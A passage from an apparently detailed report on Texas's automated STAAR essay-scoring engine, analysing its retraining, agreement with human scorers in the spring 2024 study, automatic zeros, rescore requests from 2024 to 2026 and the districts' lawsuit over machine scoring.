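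The engine is retrained partway through the testing period, and the new version rescores the earlier answers, so a student who wrote on the first day gets a score from the same version as one who wrote on the last. The new version can also flag answers for human scoring that the old version did not. If a person has already scored an answer, the human score stands.

This procedure increases the amount of human scoring. Each version marks about 10% of answers as low confidence, so together they mark between about 10%, if they mark the same answers, and 20%, if they never overlap. This is one reason people scored about 28% of the answers in spring 2024, more than the 25% the state promises.

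Some of that effort goes to answers that only the first version flagged, even though the state has since discarded that version's scores. The agency said it would consider ignoring those flags and keeping the human share at 25% by either raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random check sample. A higher threshold would let humans correct more doubtful scores, while a larger random sample would better measure the engine's accuracy on everything else.

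The random sample is now used both to check the engine and to retrain it. Cambium trains the engine on most of the answers chosen for retraining and keeps about 15% of them aside for a fair test. But the agency also reports how the retrained engine performs on the full random sample, which includes answers it was trained on. The engine should do well on those answers, so the reported results could be slightly inflated.

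Another weakness is that the answers used for retraining come from the first students to test, because their human scores are available first. This sample may leave out schools that test late. Waiting for everyone would make it more representative but leave less time before results are due. The agency instead wanted to get human scores back sooner so that it could retrain earlier.

Officials monitor scoring daily, tracking how many answers have gone to human scorers and how closely the engine's scores match theirs on each question. The agency told the Chronicle that if the scores do not match well enough, it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores all the affected answers.

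### Whether the engine is AI

The state has consistently said that its engine is not artificial intelligence like ChatGPT. Rozunick told the San Antonio Report that, unlike a generative system, which can keep extending its knowledge, the Texas engine trains only on answers to one question and cannot generalise to others. Officials also say that it does not learn from one answer to the next and that people oversee it. The agency's statement to the Chronicle described such engines as technology for examining patterns in large samples of writing.

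The engine produces only scores, codes and confidence values. A chatbot can attempt to score an essay on a question it has never seen, but the Texas engine first needs about 3,000 human-scored examples. It does not adjust itself after each essay, but Cambium retrains it on students' answers during the test, so the Tribune's report that it would "always defer to its original programming" does not fit what happened that spring.

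The claim that the engine is not AI is harder to defend. Walter Stroup, a former education professor at the University of Texas, pointed out to the Chronicle that the state trains models on example essays and then has them rate new ones, which is machine learning. A trustee in Kovacs's district also implied that the engine is AI, alluding to the saying about what walks and quacks like a duck. The Texas Education Agency seems to have become wary of the word "training". In December 2023 it used the word freely for both people and the engine, but in the study of the spring 2024 tests it wrote about "programming" the engine and about "programmed human raters".

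None of this shows whether the scores are right, and a simple scoring formula needs checking as much as a chatbot does. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, calls the engine AI, but he told the Chronicle that he worried more about whether the state would keep checking it, because "people stop checking" over time.

However, the label could have had legal consequences. *H.B. No. 148*, by state representative Garcia Hernandez, proposed banning artificial intelligence from scoring written answers starting in 2026–27. Under such a law, Texas could have kept its engine only if the agency's definition were accepted. The state was still using the engine in October 2026.

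### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The basic procedure has stayed in place. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas Assessment Program Updates for the 2025–2026 School Year* (2025) lists no changes to the engine. One of the listed changes lets districts download students' written answers for a whole school or district from spring 2026, which makes it much easier for them to look for doubtful scores.

In December 2025, Texas began automatically rescoring essays by students who were one point short of the next performance level, starting with the high school English exams. Human scorers do the rescoring, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The extra step delayed some results, and the Texas Education Agency (2026) sent districts a one-time report comparing the original and new essay scores.

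Unlike the others, this rule has the state pay for a human read because one more point would change the student's result, even when the engine is quite confident about the essay. That is a sensible use of scorers' time, but a student who reached the level by one point does not get an automatic second read. Even if the engine scores too high as often as too low, correcting only the scores of students just below the line would raise the number who reach it.

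House Bill 8 will require automatic rescoring from 2027–28, but Texas has already started. The governor signed the bill on 17 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's *HB 8* (2025). The version summarised in the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) calls for a rescore if the agency determines that a student's writing score "improved by one point". This wording is puzzling if read literally, because nobody knows whether a score will improve until someone rescores the essay. The agency's rule about performance levels is a workable interpretation. The bill also replaces STAAR with a new set of tests by 2027–28 and gives classroom teachers a part in setting the grading standards for writing.

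In another round of rescoring, about 27,200 students gained credit in September 2026 after experts reviewed "text entry" questions, where the answer is a number, a word or a phrase. The engine was not involved because it scores only the longer written answers, and people still review at least a quarter of those, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026).

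The Texas Education Agency's *Grade 6 Reading Language Arts Constructed-Response Scoring Guide* (2026) tells teachers that "two different scorers" score each essay and that the state adds the scores. This can mislead teachers, because when the engine scores an essay alone, both scorers are models.

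## What the Texas human checks measured in spring 2024

The best evidence on the Texas engine's accuracy is a study of the April 2024 reading and writing tests. The Texas Education Agency published the study, but Cambium carried it out and was assessing its own engine. Still, the study reports results for each question separately, in enough detail for an outsider to check many of the claims.

The spring 2024 study seems to be the latest of its kind. In July 2026 the Texas Education Agency listed hybrid scoring studies for spring 2023 and spring 2024, but none for 2025 or 2026. Cambium has to train the engine on each new question, so good results in 2024 do not show how well it scored later questions.

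### Who scored the answers

The 2024 study covers 9,690,388 answers to 24 questions. About 3.2 million were essays and the rest were short answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's introduction, people scored 28.2% of the answers and the engine alone scored 72.2%, which adds up to 100.4%. Based on the counts for each question, the engine's share was 71.8%, which is also the figure the agency gives later.

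| Why a person read the answer | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check sample | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Condition code | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low confidence value | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Total (shares rounded) | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

On three of the 24 questions, people read slightly less than the 25% of responses the state promises. The share ranged from 23.6% for the English II essay, which most students write in tenth grade, to 37.5% for the grade 5 essay.

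Only the random check sample, about a third of what people read, could measure the engine's general accuracy.

### Agreement on the random check sample

Cambium removed answers with condition codes from the random sample, which left 917,312 answers. It applied the usual limits on exact agreement, QWK and SMD, and all 24 questions met them.

The engine did best on one-point questions, which ask students to rewrite a sentence or two, and gave the same score as people on 93% to 98% of those answers. On two-point questions about a reading passage, it matched people on 72% to 82% of answers. On 15 of the 16 short-answer questions, the engine agreed with the final human score more often than two people agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the engine because an expert had settled some of the final scores. Perelman made the same objection to the 2012 competition, but it matters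 less here because only a quarter of short answers had a second reader.

The exception was an English II question about a passage. Two human scorers agreed on 84.1% of the answers, and the engine agreed with human scorers on 79.5%. The 4.6-point gap was just under the 5.25-point limit.

Essays were harder to score. The table shows the results on the state's reporting scales, where ideas are worth up to 6 points and conventions up to 4.

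| Essay | Ideas: same score | Ideas: 2 or more points apart | Ideas: QWK | Conventions: same score | Conventions: 2 or more points apart | Conventions: QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 58.9% | 7.2% | 0.87 | 57.3% | 7.5% | 0.83 |
| Grade 4 | 49.3% | 10.6% | 0.87 | 54.4% | 8.7% | 0.82 |
| Grade 5 | 53.7% | 11.6% | 0.86 | 60.4% | 9.6% | 0.83 |
| Grade 6 | 52.4% | 12.9% | 0.88 | 56.1% | 11.5% | 0.81 |
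| Grade 7 | 53.8% | 8.2% | 0.90 | 55.7% | 8.8% | 0.83 |
| Grade 8 | 53.7% | 7.9% | 0.90 | 59.1% | 7.0% | 0.86 |
| English I | 59.0% | 7.0% | 0.92 | 61.1% | 7.0% | 0.88 |
| English II | 49.8% | 12.2% | 0.87 | 58.8% | 11.5% | 0.82 |

Every QWK is well above the required 0.70, but the engine and the human readers gave different scores for ideas to between 41% and 51% of essays. Most of these scores differed by one point, but on the grade 6 essay they differed by at least two points for about one student in eight. The agency gives no agreement rate for the total score out of 10, where differences on the two traits can add up or cancel out.

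### How closely people agree with each other

No figure exists for how often people reproduce each other's essay scores on the reported scales. Each reported score is the sum of two readings, so measuring this would require another two people to read the same essay, which the state does not have them do.

A comparison is possible one step earlier, before the scores are added, because each of the engine's two models imitates one reader. These are the averages for both traits on all eight essays in the random sample:

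| Comparison | Exact agreement | QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 and reader 2 | 66.5% | 0.74 |
| Reader 1 and model 1 | 66.5% | 0.76 |
| Reader 2 and model 2 | 70.6% | 0.79 |

So model 1 matched a reader as often as another reader did, and model 2 matched one more often. The two models seem to differ by more than their training data would suggest, since the Texas Education Agency calls model 1 "the classical model", which implies that model 2 uses another method. On grade 7 conventions, the readers averaged 0.97 and 0.96, while model 1 averaged 0.90 and model 2 averaged 1.15. Model 2 fell outside the SMD limit there, and model 1 fell outside it on grade 3 conventions, where it scored too low. Both essays still passed because the limits applied to the summed scores. In grade 7, the two models' errors partly cancelled out. In grade 3, both models scored below the readers, but model 2 was close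 enough to them to keep the sum within the limit.

A rough calculation can suggest how closely two pairs of people would agree on the summed scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in testing, estimates how consistent a score becomes when it combines two readings instead of one:

consistency of the sum = 2r ÷ (1 + r)

Here r is the agreement between single readings. For ideas, the two readers' average QWK was 0.77, so the formula gives 1.54 ÷ 1.77, or 0.87. The engine's average QWK with the summed human score was 0.88. For conventions, the formula's result and the engine's QWK are both about 0.83. This comparison is only a guide, because the formula was designed for correlations and assumes that readers' mistakes are unrelated. But it suggests that the engine agrees with a pair of readers about as well as another pair would, and that many of the mismatches in the essay table would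 also occur if people scored everything.

### The answers held back from training

The Texas Education Agency explains in a footnote that human agreement looked "falsely high" in the answers supplied for retraining because the two human readers had agreed on most of them. This affects the roughly 15% of those answers that Cambium held back, which ought otherwise to provide the fairest test of the engine.

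Missing disagreements make agreement look higher than it is. If two readers agree on 650 of 1,000 essays and 200 of their disagreements are missing from the data, their agreement rate appears to be 81% (650 of 800) instead of 65%. The real effect was smaller. Average QWK between the two readers was 0.81 on the held-back essays and 0.74 on the full random sample. The agency does not explain why the disagreements were missing. One possible reason is that an essay needing an expert's decision takes longer to come back.

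The selection raises human agreement, which makes the relative limits harder for the engine to meet. But essays on which two people agree are probably clearer cases, so they should also be easier for the engine to score. The agency kept the inflated human agreement rate for essays, but for short answers it used the rate from the full random sample.

The full random sample avoids this problem but includes answers from the engine's training, which made up about an eighth of the essays and a quarter of the short answers. Without them, the English II question that only just passed might not have done so. On 1,919 held-back answers, the engine matched people 77.0% of the time, about 7 points below the human rate, so the question failed. On the full sample it matched them 79.5% of the time and the question passed. Cambium's statement that every question met the criteria is therefore correct for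 the full sample.

The English II essay had the least retraining data. By the time of retraining, 2,515 essays, or 6% of its random sample, had come back. The held-back portion was 376 essays, so the margin of error on exact agreement is about 5 percentage points either way. Lack of data may explain some of the engine's trouble with this essay, but the grade 4 essay had three times as much retraining data and a similar rate of agreement on ideas.

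### Averages, zeros and top scores

People scored a random tenth of the essays, so the average of their scores is a good estimate of what the state average would have been if people had scored every essay. It was very close to the average of the final scores. The largest difference was in English II, where the final scores averaged 5.22 out of 10 and the human scores averaged 5.02. In grade 6, the final scores averaged 4.09, which was lower than the human average of 4.21.

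The average essay scores, at least for essays without condition codes, give little evidence that the engine would cause fewer students to pass the reading and writing tests. ESC Region 13 lists that fear among misconceptions.

On the grade 5 essay, the engine's average score for ideas was 1.75, close to the human average of 1.73, but the scores were distributed differently. People gave 47% of the sample a zero, while the engine gave a zero to 38%. The engine gave 18% of the essays a 1, twice the human share. It also gave fewer high scores, which offset the effect of fewer zeros on its average.

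The engine gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did on all eight essays. This comparison leaves out the essays that got an automatic zero because of a condition code, so it does not show whether students received fewer zeros overall.

Strong writers sometimes scored lower with the engine than with human scorers. In grade 3, people gave full marks for conventions to 16% of the sampled essays, and the engine to 9%. In grade 6, people gave 27% of essays a 5 or 6 for ideas, compared with the engine's 21%. On the English II essay, however, the engine gave more top scores for ideas than people did.

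### Student groups

Cambium repeated the comparison for girls and boys, for Black, Latino and White students, for economically disadvantaged students, and for emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. The 2023 study had no separate results for the last two groups, according to ESC Region 13's summary.

The differences between groups were small. Average exact agreement on the essays' ideas scores ranged from 50.8% for White students to 57.3% for emergent bilingual students. QWK was between 0.87 and 0.89 for every group. The engine's average ideas score was 0.02 to 0.04 of a standard deviation above the human average in each group.

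Agreement may be higher for emergent bilingual students because more of them score zero and those essays are easier to match, rather than because the engine scores their writing better. The SMD figures are better evidence on fairness because they would show whether the engine consistently marked a group down. The largest gap on an essay was for White students, a group that critics of machine scoring don't usually worry about. In grade 3 conventions, the engine's average for them was 0.15 of a standard deviation below the human average, which is right at the limit, compared with 0.08 for emergent bilingual students.

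All the essay questions passed for every group. The only failures were for boys and for emergent bilingual students, both on the English II short-answer question that had narrowly passed overall.

These results are reassuring about the groups Cambium examined. ACARA had no similar evidence for Australia, where neither study compared groups. But the Texas study has no separate figures for Asian students or students with disabilities, and some of the evidence Perelman cited in Australia concerned Mandarin speakers. The comparison also treats human scores as the standard, so it would miss any bias the engine learned from people.

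Texas could also test the engine on papers that already have an approved score. The state regularly gives such papers to human scorers and dismisses scorers who repeatedly score them incorrectly, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Technical Digest 2023–2024*. The study includes no results for the engine on such papers, although New Jersey prefers that kind of test.

### Essays with low confidence values

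The engine's results were much worse on the essays it flagged as doubtful. The table gives the range across the eight essay questions.

| Measure | Random check sample | Low-confidence essays |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas: same score | 49–59% | 33–50% |
| Ideas: 2 or more points apart | 7–13% | 10–29% |
| Ideas: QWK | 0.86–0.92 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Conventions: same score | 54–61% | 27–44% |
| Conventions: 2 or more points apart | 7–12% | 9–30% |
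| Conventions: QWK | 0.81–0.88 | 0.38–0.67 |

The engine's poor results on the flagged essays suggest that its confidence values do identify essays it scores poorly. Human scores replaced the engine's on all of these essays, which sometimes clearly benefited students. On the English I essay, the average conventions score for flagged essays rose from 1.83 to 2.27.

People also found these essays difficult. Exact agreement between two readers was 12 percentage points lower than on the random sample, while the two models' agreement with readers fell by 14 and 19 points. The gap was wider on short answers, where human agreement fell by 6 points and the engine's by 15. Low confidence on a short answer therefore often reflected a weakness of the engine, but on an essay it often meant that the right score was debatable. A human score was still an improvement, though another pair of readers might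 well have given a different one.

The random sample includes some low-confidence essays too, so it slightly understates agreement on the essays that the engine scored alone. In grade 7, the engine had low confidence in about 29% of the essays that were neither in the random sample nor given an automatic zero. It matched people's ideas scores on 40.6% of those, compared with 53.8% of the random sample. If the sample had the same mix, agreement on the other 71% must have been about

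(53.8 − 0.29 × 40.6) ÷ 0.71 = 59%

The same estimate for the other essays ranges from 52% to 63%. People would probably have given a different ideas score to about 800,000 of the nearly 2 million essays that the engine scored alone, excluding automatic zeros. These differences can't simply be counted as mistakes, because a second pair of people would also have changed many of the scores.

### Zeros that no person read

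These agreement figures exclude essays that got an automatic zero. About 10% of all essays, or roughly 320,000, got one, as did nearly 16% of grade 3 essays and about 2% of short answers.

| Essay | Automatic zeros | Too short | Copied | Random sample as share of all essays | Random sample as share of essays without automatic zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 3 | 15.7% | 9.6% | 5.4% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
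| Grade 4 | 11.3% | 4.6% | 6.1% | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Grade 5 | 7.3% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 9.3% | 10.1% |
| Grade 6 | 8.3% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| Grade 7 | 7.2% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Grade 8 | 8.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% | 10.0% |
| English I | 12.4% | 5.7% | 3.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| English II | 9.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% | 9.1% | 10.0% |

The last two columns suggest that Cambium drew the random sample only after setting the automatic zeros aside. The sample is a varying share of all essays but almost exactly a tenth of those left after the zeros are removed. The agency does not say directly that the sample was drawn this way, but it puts the automatic zeros before the random selection when it describes the steps in order. If the sample was drawn this way, the random check could never have found a wrong automatic zero.

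According to the *Technical Digest*, the only unscorable answers the engine handles alone are blank or indecipherable ones, and a supervisor confirms the code given to any others. In the study, however, copied and very short essays got a zero without a human reading them.

Many of these zeros were surely right. A student who writes eight words or fewer has not written an essay, and human scorers often gave a zero for ideas even to essays that passed the automatic checks. The roughly 125,000 zeros for copying are more doubtful. The engine gave this zero when at least 80% of an essay exactly matched the passage, the question or the directions, so a 300-word essay could contain up to about 60 words of the student's own and still get a zero.

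Another of the engine's codes shows why a human check is worthwhile. On the grade 4 essay, the engine predicted that people would call 532 essays unscorable. The state sent them to experts, who gave about half of them at least one point for ideas. The copying code measures overlap instead of making a prediction, so its error rate could be much lower, but nobody reported one. Reading a random tenth of the essays coded as copied would have added only about 12,500 to the 942,000 that people read anyway.

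A third code flagged answers with too many unfamiliar words. On every question, the experts gave a zero to at least 97% of these answers, so the agency suggested that it might stop sending them to people. But on the grade 3 essay, about 3% of the 1,868 flagged essays earned points for ideas. If such essays automatically received a zero, about 56 children would lose points.

### What a random sample can detect

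For the essays it covered, the random sample was large enough to measure averages very precisely, but it was much less suited to finding rare faults. Suppose a fault in the engine adds four points to the ideas score of one grade 7 essay in every 1,000. The average rises by 4 ÷ 1,000, or 0.004 points. With a sample of 36,000 essays, the margin of error on the gap between the engine's average and the human average is about 0.009 points, so a change of 0.004 would be too small to detect.

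QWK would also fall only slightly, by about 0.002 from 0.90, and exact agreement would fall by no more than 0.1 of a percentage point. If the engine's scores were otherwise right on average, the fault would have to affect about 7% of essays before SMD reached the limit of 0.15.

A scoring error that affected one essay in 1,000 would still appear in about 36 of the 36,000 sampled essays, each with a large gap between the engine's score and the human readers' scores. But about 3,000 grade 7 essays in the real sample had ideas scores that differed by two points or more, and the agency reports these only as a single percentage. Someone would have to sort them by the size of the gap and read the worst cases to notice that 36 had something in common.

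Even then, officials would have to work out what set those essays apart before they could find and rescore the 300 or more others across the state.

A fault that affects very few students may not appear in the sample at all. If it affects k essays and people read a random tenth, the chance that they read at least one is

1 − 0.9ᵏ

The chance is 10% for one essay, 65% for ten and 90% for 22. Even then, the reader would see one odd score and have no reason to suspect a wider fault.

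The same problem arises for a school. If 100 students take a test, people read about ten of their essays for the random check. At the grade 7 rate of agreement, people would normally give four or five of those ten a different ideas score from the engine's. Seven mismatches might mean the engine handled the school's style of writing badly, but about one school in nine would have seven or more by chance. Texas has thousands of schools, so a search for such cases would produce far more false alarms than real problems.

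If the engine scored almost every essay from a school a full point too low, a sample of ten would probably reveal the error, but an average gap of half a point would be hard to tell from chance. Cambium reported no results by school or district, so even the larger errors would have gone unnoticed unless officials looked for them separately.

Neither a school that doubts its scores nor the state can therefore use the statewide results to settle whether those scores are right. In 2025, more than a third of the exams that Dallas submitted for human rescoring came back with higher scores, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The district chose which exams to submit, so that rate is weak evidence of the engine's average accuracy, and the engine could still pass every test on a random sample.

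## Zeros, rescore requests and a lawsuit in Texas, 2023 to 2026

### The December 2023 zeros

The first dispute about the Texas engine was over the December 2023 tests, so the study of the spring 2024 tests could not settle it. Defender Network reported that about 80% of students who took the English II exam and about 70% in English I got a zero on the essay. In spring 2023, when people scored every essay, about a quarter of high school students got a zero. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, thought the difference cast doubt on the state's assurance that the engine scored essays as people did.

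State officials replied that the December students were a different group, because most were retaking an exam after a low score. The Texas Education Agency's *State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness Summary Report* (2023) shows that 76,674 of the 92,007 students who took English II that December, or 83%, were retesting. Retesting students averaged 9.1 of the 32 points for writing, which covers more than the essay, while first-time students averaged 15.8.

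Retesting explains part of the rise but probably not all of it. In spring 2023, human scorers gave a zero to 19% of first-time students and about half of retesters. At those rates, December's mix of students would have produced

0.17 × 19% + 0.83 × 50% = 45%

That is far more than a quarter but far less than 80%. If first-time students had done as well as in spring, about 92% of the retesters would have had to score zero to bring the total to 80%. Some students who did reasonably well on the rest of the exam also got zeros. Since 62,712 students failed English II, at an 80% rate roughly 11,000 or more passed despite a zero on the essay.

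The state's other explanation was the new rubric, which clearly mattered, since zeros had jumped before the engine scored anything. KERA News' *Almost half of Texas fourth graders scored a zero* (2024) reported that 46% of fourth graders got a zero in spring 2023, compared with about 5% of students before the redesign. Under the old rubric, even weak students rarely got zeros. In December 2019, about 71% of English II students failed the exam, but only 3% got a zero on the essay, according to the Texas Education Agency's *State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness Constructed Responses Summary Report* (2019).

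However, the new rubric applied in both spring and December 2023, so it cannot explain the difference. The December retesters may have been weaker than the spring ones, or the engine may have scored too low. Many students may also have misread the December question, in which case even good scorers would have given an unusual number of zeros. Chris Rozunick, the state's head of test development, told the Star-Telegram that a clear and well-constructed answer gets no points if it doesn't address the question.

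In March 2024 the Texas Education Agency let districts find out how many of their zeros were blank answers, how many had condition codes and how many were ordinary text. Districts could then make an appointment to read the ordinary answers. Officials would not discuss the scoring, explain the rubric or take rescore requests at the appointment, because the state might reuse the questions. Districts had 11 days to sign up.

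ESC Region 13 later told schools that the essays "were scored appropriately" and that students had gone off topic or failed to answer the question. That may well be true of the essays educators saw, but looking at an essay is different from scoring it again without knowing the first score. People had scored about a quarter of the December answers, so the state could have run a better check by comparing how often people and the engine gave zeros on a random sample. It has listed no such study for December.

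Complaints about zeros continued after the spring 2024 tests. Superintendents of large and small districts questioned the engine, and the agency again attributed the zeros to the rubric, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*. The evidence from those tests supports the agency's explanation, since human scorers gave more zeros for ideas than the engine did in the random check sample.

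### How schools request a rescore

A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the answer. Its testing coordinator files the request in the state's online system, along with a purchase order number. The district pays $50, twice the maximum that Ohio's contractor can charge, unless the score rises. A rescore cannot lower the score. Parents can also request one.

If the district files a rescore request during an official window, a higher score counts towards both the student's result and the state's rating of the school. If it files later, the higher score counts only for the student.

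Requests for reading tests have grown quickly, according to Menchaca:

| Tests | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Spring 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 | About 28% |
| Spring 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

The 2025 increases come from a July count, reported by the Longview News-Journal and made while the state was still working through requests. The 2024 total is also uncertain, because Dallas alone said it had asked for a review of more than 4,600 answers that year, more than the state's figure for all of Texas. The district may have counted answers in other subjects or from other test dates.

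Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the growth in rescoring requests to superintendents talking to each other and to press coverage. Rachel White, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, attributed it to teachers who read their students' essays and increasingly disagreed with the scores, which she said pointed to "a bit of a trust problem", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026).

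The falling success rate fits Matney's account better. Districts that send in more essays will usually have to include weaker cases, so a smaller share of scores should rise even if scoring is as accurate as before. But the rates are harder to compare after December 2025, when automatic rescoring began for students one point below a performance level. Because those students were already covered, at least one district submitted essays from students two points below, who need a larger change to benefit.

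### What a higher score proves

Rescoring would raise many scores even if every scorer were equally good. Suppose two fair scorings of 1,000 essays agree on 600, and the second is higher on 200 and lower on 200. Under the Texas rule, the second scoring raises 200 scores and lowers none, so 20% of the requests succeed. If teachers leave out 500 essays whose first scores already look fair or generous, but keep all 200 that would rise, the same scoring produces a 40% success rate.

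In the random check sample from spring 2024, the engine and people gave different ideas scores to between 41% and 51% of essays. If the human score was higher in half of those cases, a human rescore of randomly chosen essays would raise the ideas score on 20% to 25% of them. The statewide rates of 28% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 are in or near this range, so they could occur without any special fault in the engine. They don't rule out a fault either, because a person who rereads a disputed answer may be more reluctant to change a score than a person scoring it fresh.

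Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests for rescoring, and about 37% came back with higher scores. An agency official wrote to her with much the same argument, that scores for writing vary whoever assigns them and that districts usually appeal only where an increase is reasonably likely. Rinehart accepted this but replied that the state's school ratings treat the scores as "definitive, absolute", with no allowance for error. Her objection holds even if the engine scores as well as a person, because the ratings still depend on uncertain scores.

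The state's preferred figure is no better as a measure of accuracy. Fewer than 0.5% of written answers on the 2026 reading tests had their scores changed, according to the Tribune. But more than 3.2 million students took those tests, and the 64,489 requests equal about 2% of that number. Nearly all the other scores stayed the same because nobody asked for a rescore.

### The third-grade scores in Dallas

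The 2025 rescores of third-grade tests are much harder to attribute to ordinary disagreement between scorers. Dallas submitted about 450 tests, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points on the 10-point essay scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools submitted.

Dallas submitted 5,420 tests that year, and 35% received higher scores. In grades other than third, the rate was about 30%, close to the statewide rate. The district chose the tests in every grade, so a tendency to pick promising cases can't easily explain why third graders' scores rose nearly three times as often. It might have used a stricter filter for third grade, such as sending only zeros that teachers found absurd. Even if it did, it found several hundred children whose scores a second reader thought were too low, many by a wide margin.

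Stephanie Elizalde, the Dallas superintendent, asked, "What happened in third grade?" The agency noted that writing scores vary, but that does not answer her question, because essays vary in every grade. Third-grade writing is also not unusually hard to score consistently. In spring 2024, the engine and human scorers gave the same score for ideas more often on the third-grade essay than on most of the others.

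A faulty condition code is one possible cause. Nearly 16% of third-grade essays got an automatic zero in spring 2024, the highest share of any grade. If the engine misapplied the limit for copied text to a new question in 2025, a child could get a zero for an essay that deserved 4 points or more, and the random check might never include it. This would explain the size of the increases, but it is a guess. The engine might instead have processed the essays normally but scored a common type of answer too low. The people who rescored the third-grade essays might also have been more generous than the original scorers.

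The state could narrow down the cause by listing the original score, condition code and scorer for each third-grade test whose score rose. If most had started as automatic zeros, the codes would be at fault. If people had given many of the low scores, the more likely cause would be how the state trained its scorers for that question.

By 2026 Dallas's overall results looked much the same. It submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% rose.

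### Were machine scores more likely to rise?

Of the scores that rose in 2026, the engine had originally assigned 58% and people 42%. In about 5,600 cases, a score assigned by a person changed when other people reread the essay. These percentages don't show whether the engine's scores were more likely to rise than people's. To compare them, one would need to know who had originally scored all 64,489 tests, including those whose scores stayed the same.

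The table shows how much depends on the missing figure. It assumes 13,300 increases and one original scorer for each request.

| Engine's share of all requests | Engine scores that rose | Human scores that rose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

The engine scored 72% of all reading and writing answers in spring 2024. If it had scored the same share of the tests in the rescore requests, human scores were nearly twice as likely as the engine's to rise. If it had scored only half of those tests, the engine's scores were more likely to rise. There seems to be no public count of how many unsuccessful requests involved tests first scored by the engine and how many involved tests first scored by people.

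Even with that count, the comparison would be unfair, because the state sends people the essays on which the engine has low confidence. Two human readers also disagree more often about those essays, so human scores could rise more often just because people get the harder ones. A better comparison would use only human scores from the random check sample and match them with engine scores on similar essays.

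Duncan Klussmann, a former superintendent who now teaches at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that score reports should show parents whether a person, a computer or both had graded the essay (*Most written responses on STAAR exams will be graded by a computer*, 2024). If they had, a district that submitted 5,000 tests could have worked out the two success rates itself.

### Who appeals and what changes

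More than 250 of the about 1,200 districts and charter networks in Texas requested rescores in 2026. Nearly 90% of those had at least one reading score rise, but a district that submits hundreds of tests needs only one increase to be counted in that figure.

If the state charged for every unchanged score in 2026, districts paid up to $2.6 million, or about $190 for each score that rose. Dallas could have owed about $176,000 for its unsuccessful requests in 2025. A large district can reasonably risk that money for a chance at better school ratings, but families are less likely to risk the fee. Ben Jones, principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, doubted that parents there would put up $50 for a rescore.

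Dallas paid to have 59 students' tests from his school rescored, and 22 scores rose. Seven students went from failing their English exam to passing it. Some avoided a remedial class, and one of them could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team. Another had room for an extra Advanced Placement course, and another had an easier route to graduation. The results arrived weeks after the school year ended, and these students believed until then that they had failed.

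The stakes are lower for younger children, who don't have to pass STAAR to move up a grade. Schools have more to lose, because the state uses STAAR results to rate each one from A to F, and five failing years in a row at one campus can lead to a state takeover of its district. Some districts also tie teachers' raises to students' results. Dallas officials estimated that automatic and requested rescores together lifted one campus from a D to a C and four from a C to a B in 2026.

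These incentives affect which essays get a second reading. North East, a district in San Antonio, reviewed its students' scores and submitted none for rescoring because it decided that doing so would not help its scores or ratings. A district with limited money has most reason to pay for rescoring students just below a performance level, even if other students' scores are more doubtful. Because rescoring can only raise scores, a school in a district that requests it gains an advantage in the ratings over an equally good school in a district that does not.

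The state avoided this problem in September 2026, when it corrected the scoring of short typed answers without requiring districts to apply or pay. The engine had not scored these answers. An agency spokesman gave the example of accepting "ferst" for "first", according to The Gilmer Mirror. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised the scores on about 1.7% of them. It helped roughly twice as many students as the requested rescores did that year, and it raised the ratings of nine campuses and five districts.

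### The districts' lawsuit

Five districts sued Mike Morath, the state education commissioner, on 12 August 2024, three days before he was due to publish that year's school ratings. A judge in Travis County blocked publication the same day. Another 28 districts joined the suit just before a hearing in September, after which the judge extended the block. The districts blamed the new scoring system for low reading scores, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

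Machine scoring was one of their four arguments. They also said that the commissioner had announced his standards too late and had raised a target for high schools when it was too late to respond, and they challenged the independence of the experts who had approved STAAR. The appeal court had already rejected the other three arguments in an earlier case brought by 121 districts.

Texas officials are normally immune from lawsuits over how they do their jobs, so the districts had to show that Morath would be acting beyond his legal authority if he issued ratings based on machine-scored tests. The Fifteenth Court of Appeals ruled in *Morath v. Pecos-Barstow-Toyah Independent School District* on 3 July 2025 that they had not shown this. It lifted the block and dismissed the claims against him.

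The state's main expert on scoring was Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who specialises in educational measurement and sits on the committee that advises Texas on its tests. Ho testified that machine scoring saves time and money and gives a better result than a second human reading. He thought the evidence showed that the low results came from a real fall in achievement, not the scoring system. James Pellegrino, another committee member, said he knew of no evidence that the scoring was invalid or unreliable.

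Ho's claim about a second human roughly matches the spring 2024 figures for ordinary essays. But both men were defending a programme they advised, and a well-prepared opponent could have asked them about automatic zeros or the questions that only just passed. The districts called no expert in testing. Their witnesses were administrators who described results they could not explain, such as a drop of eight percentage points in fifth-grade science. The state's director of assessment pointed out that those children had been in first grade when schools closed for the pandemic.

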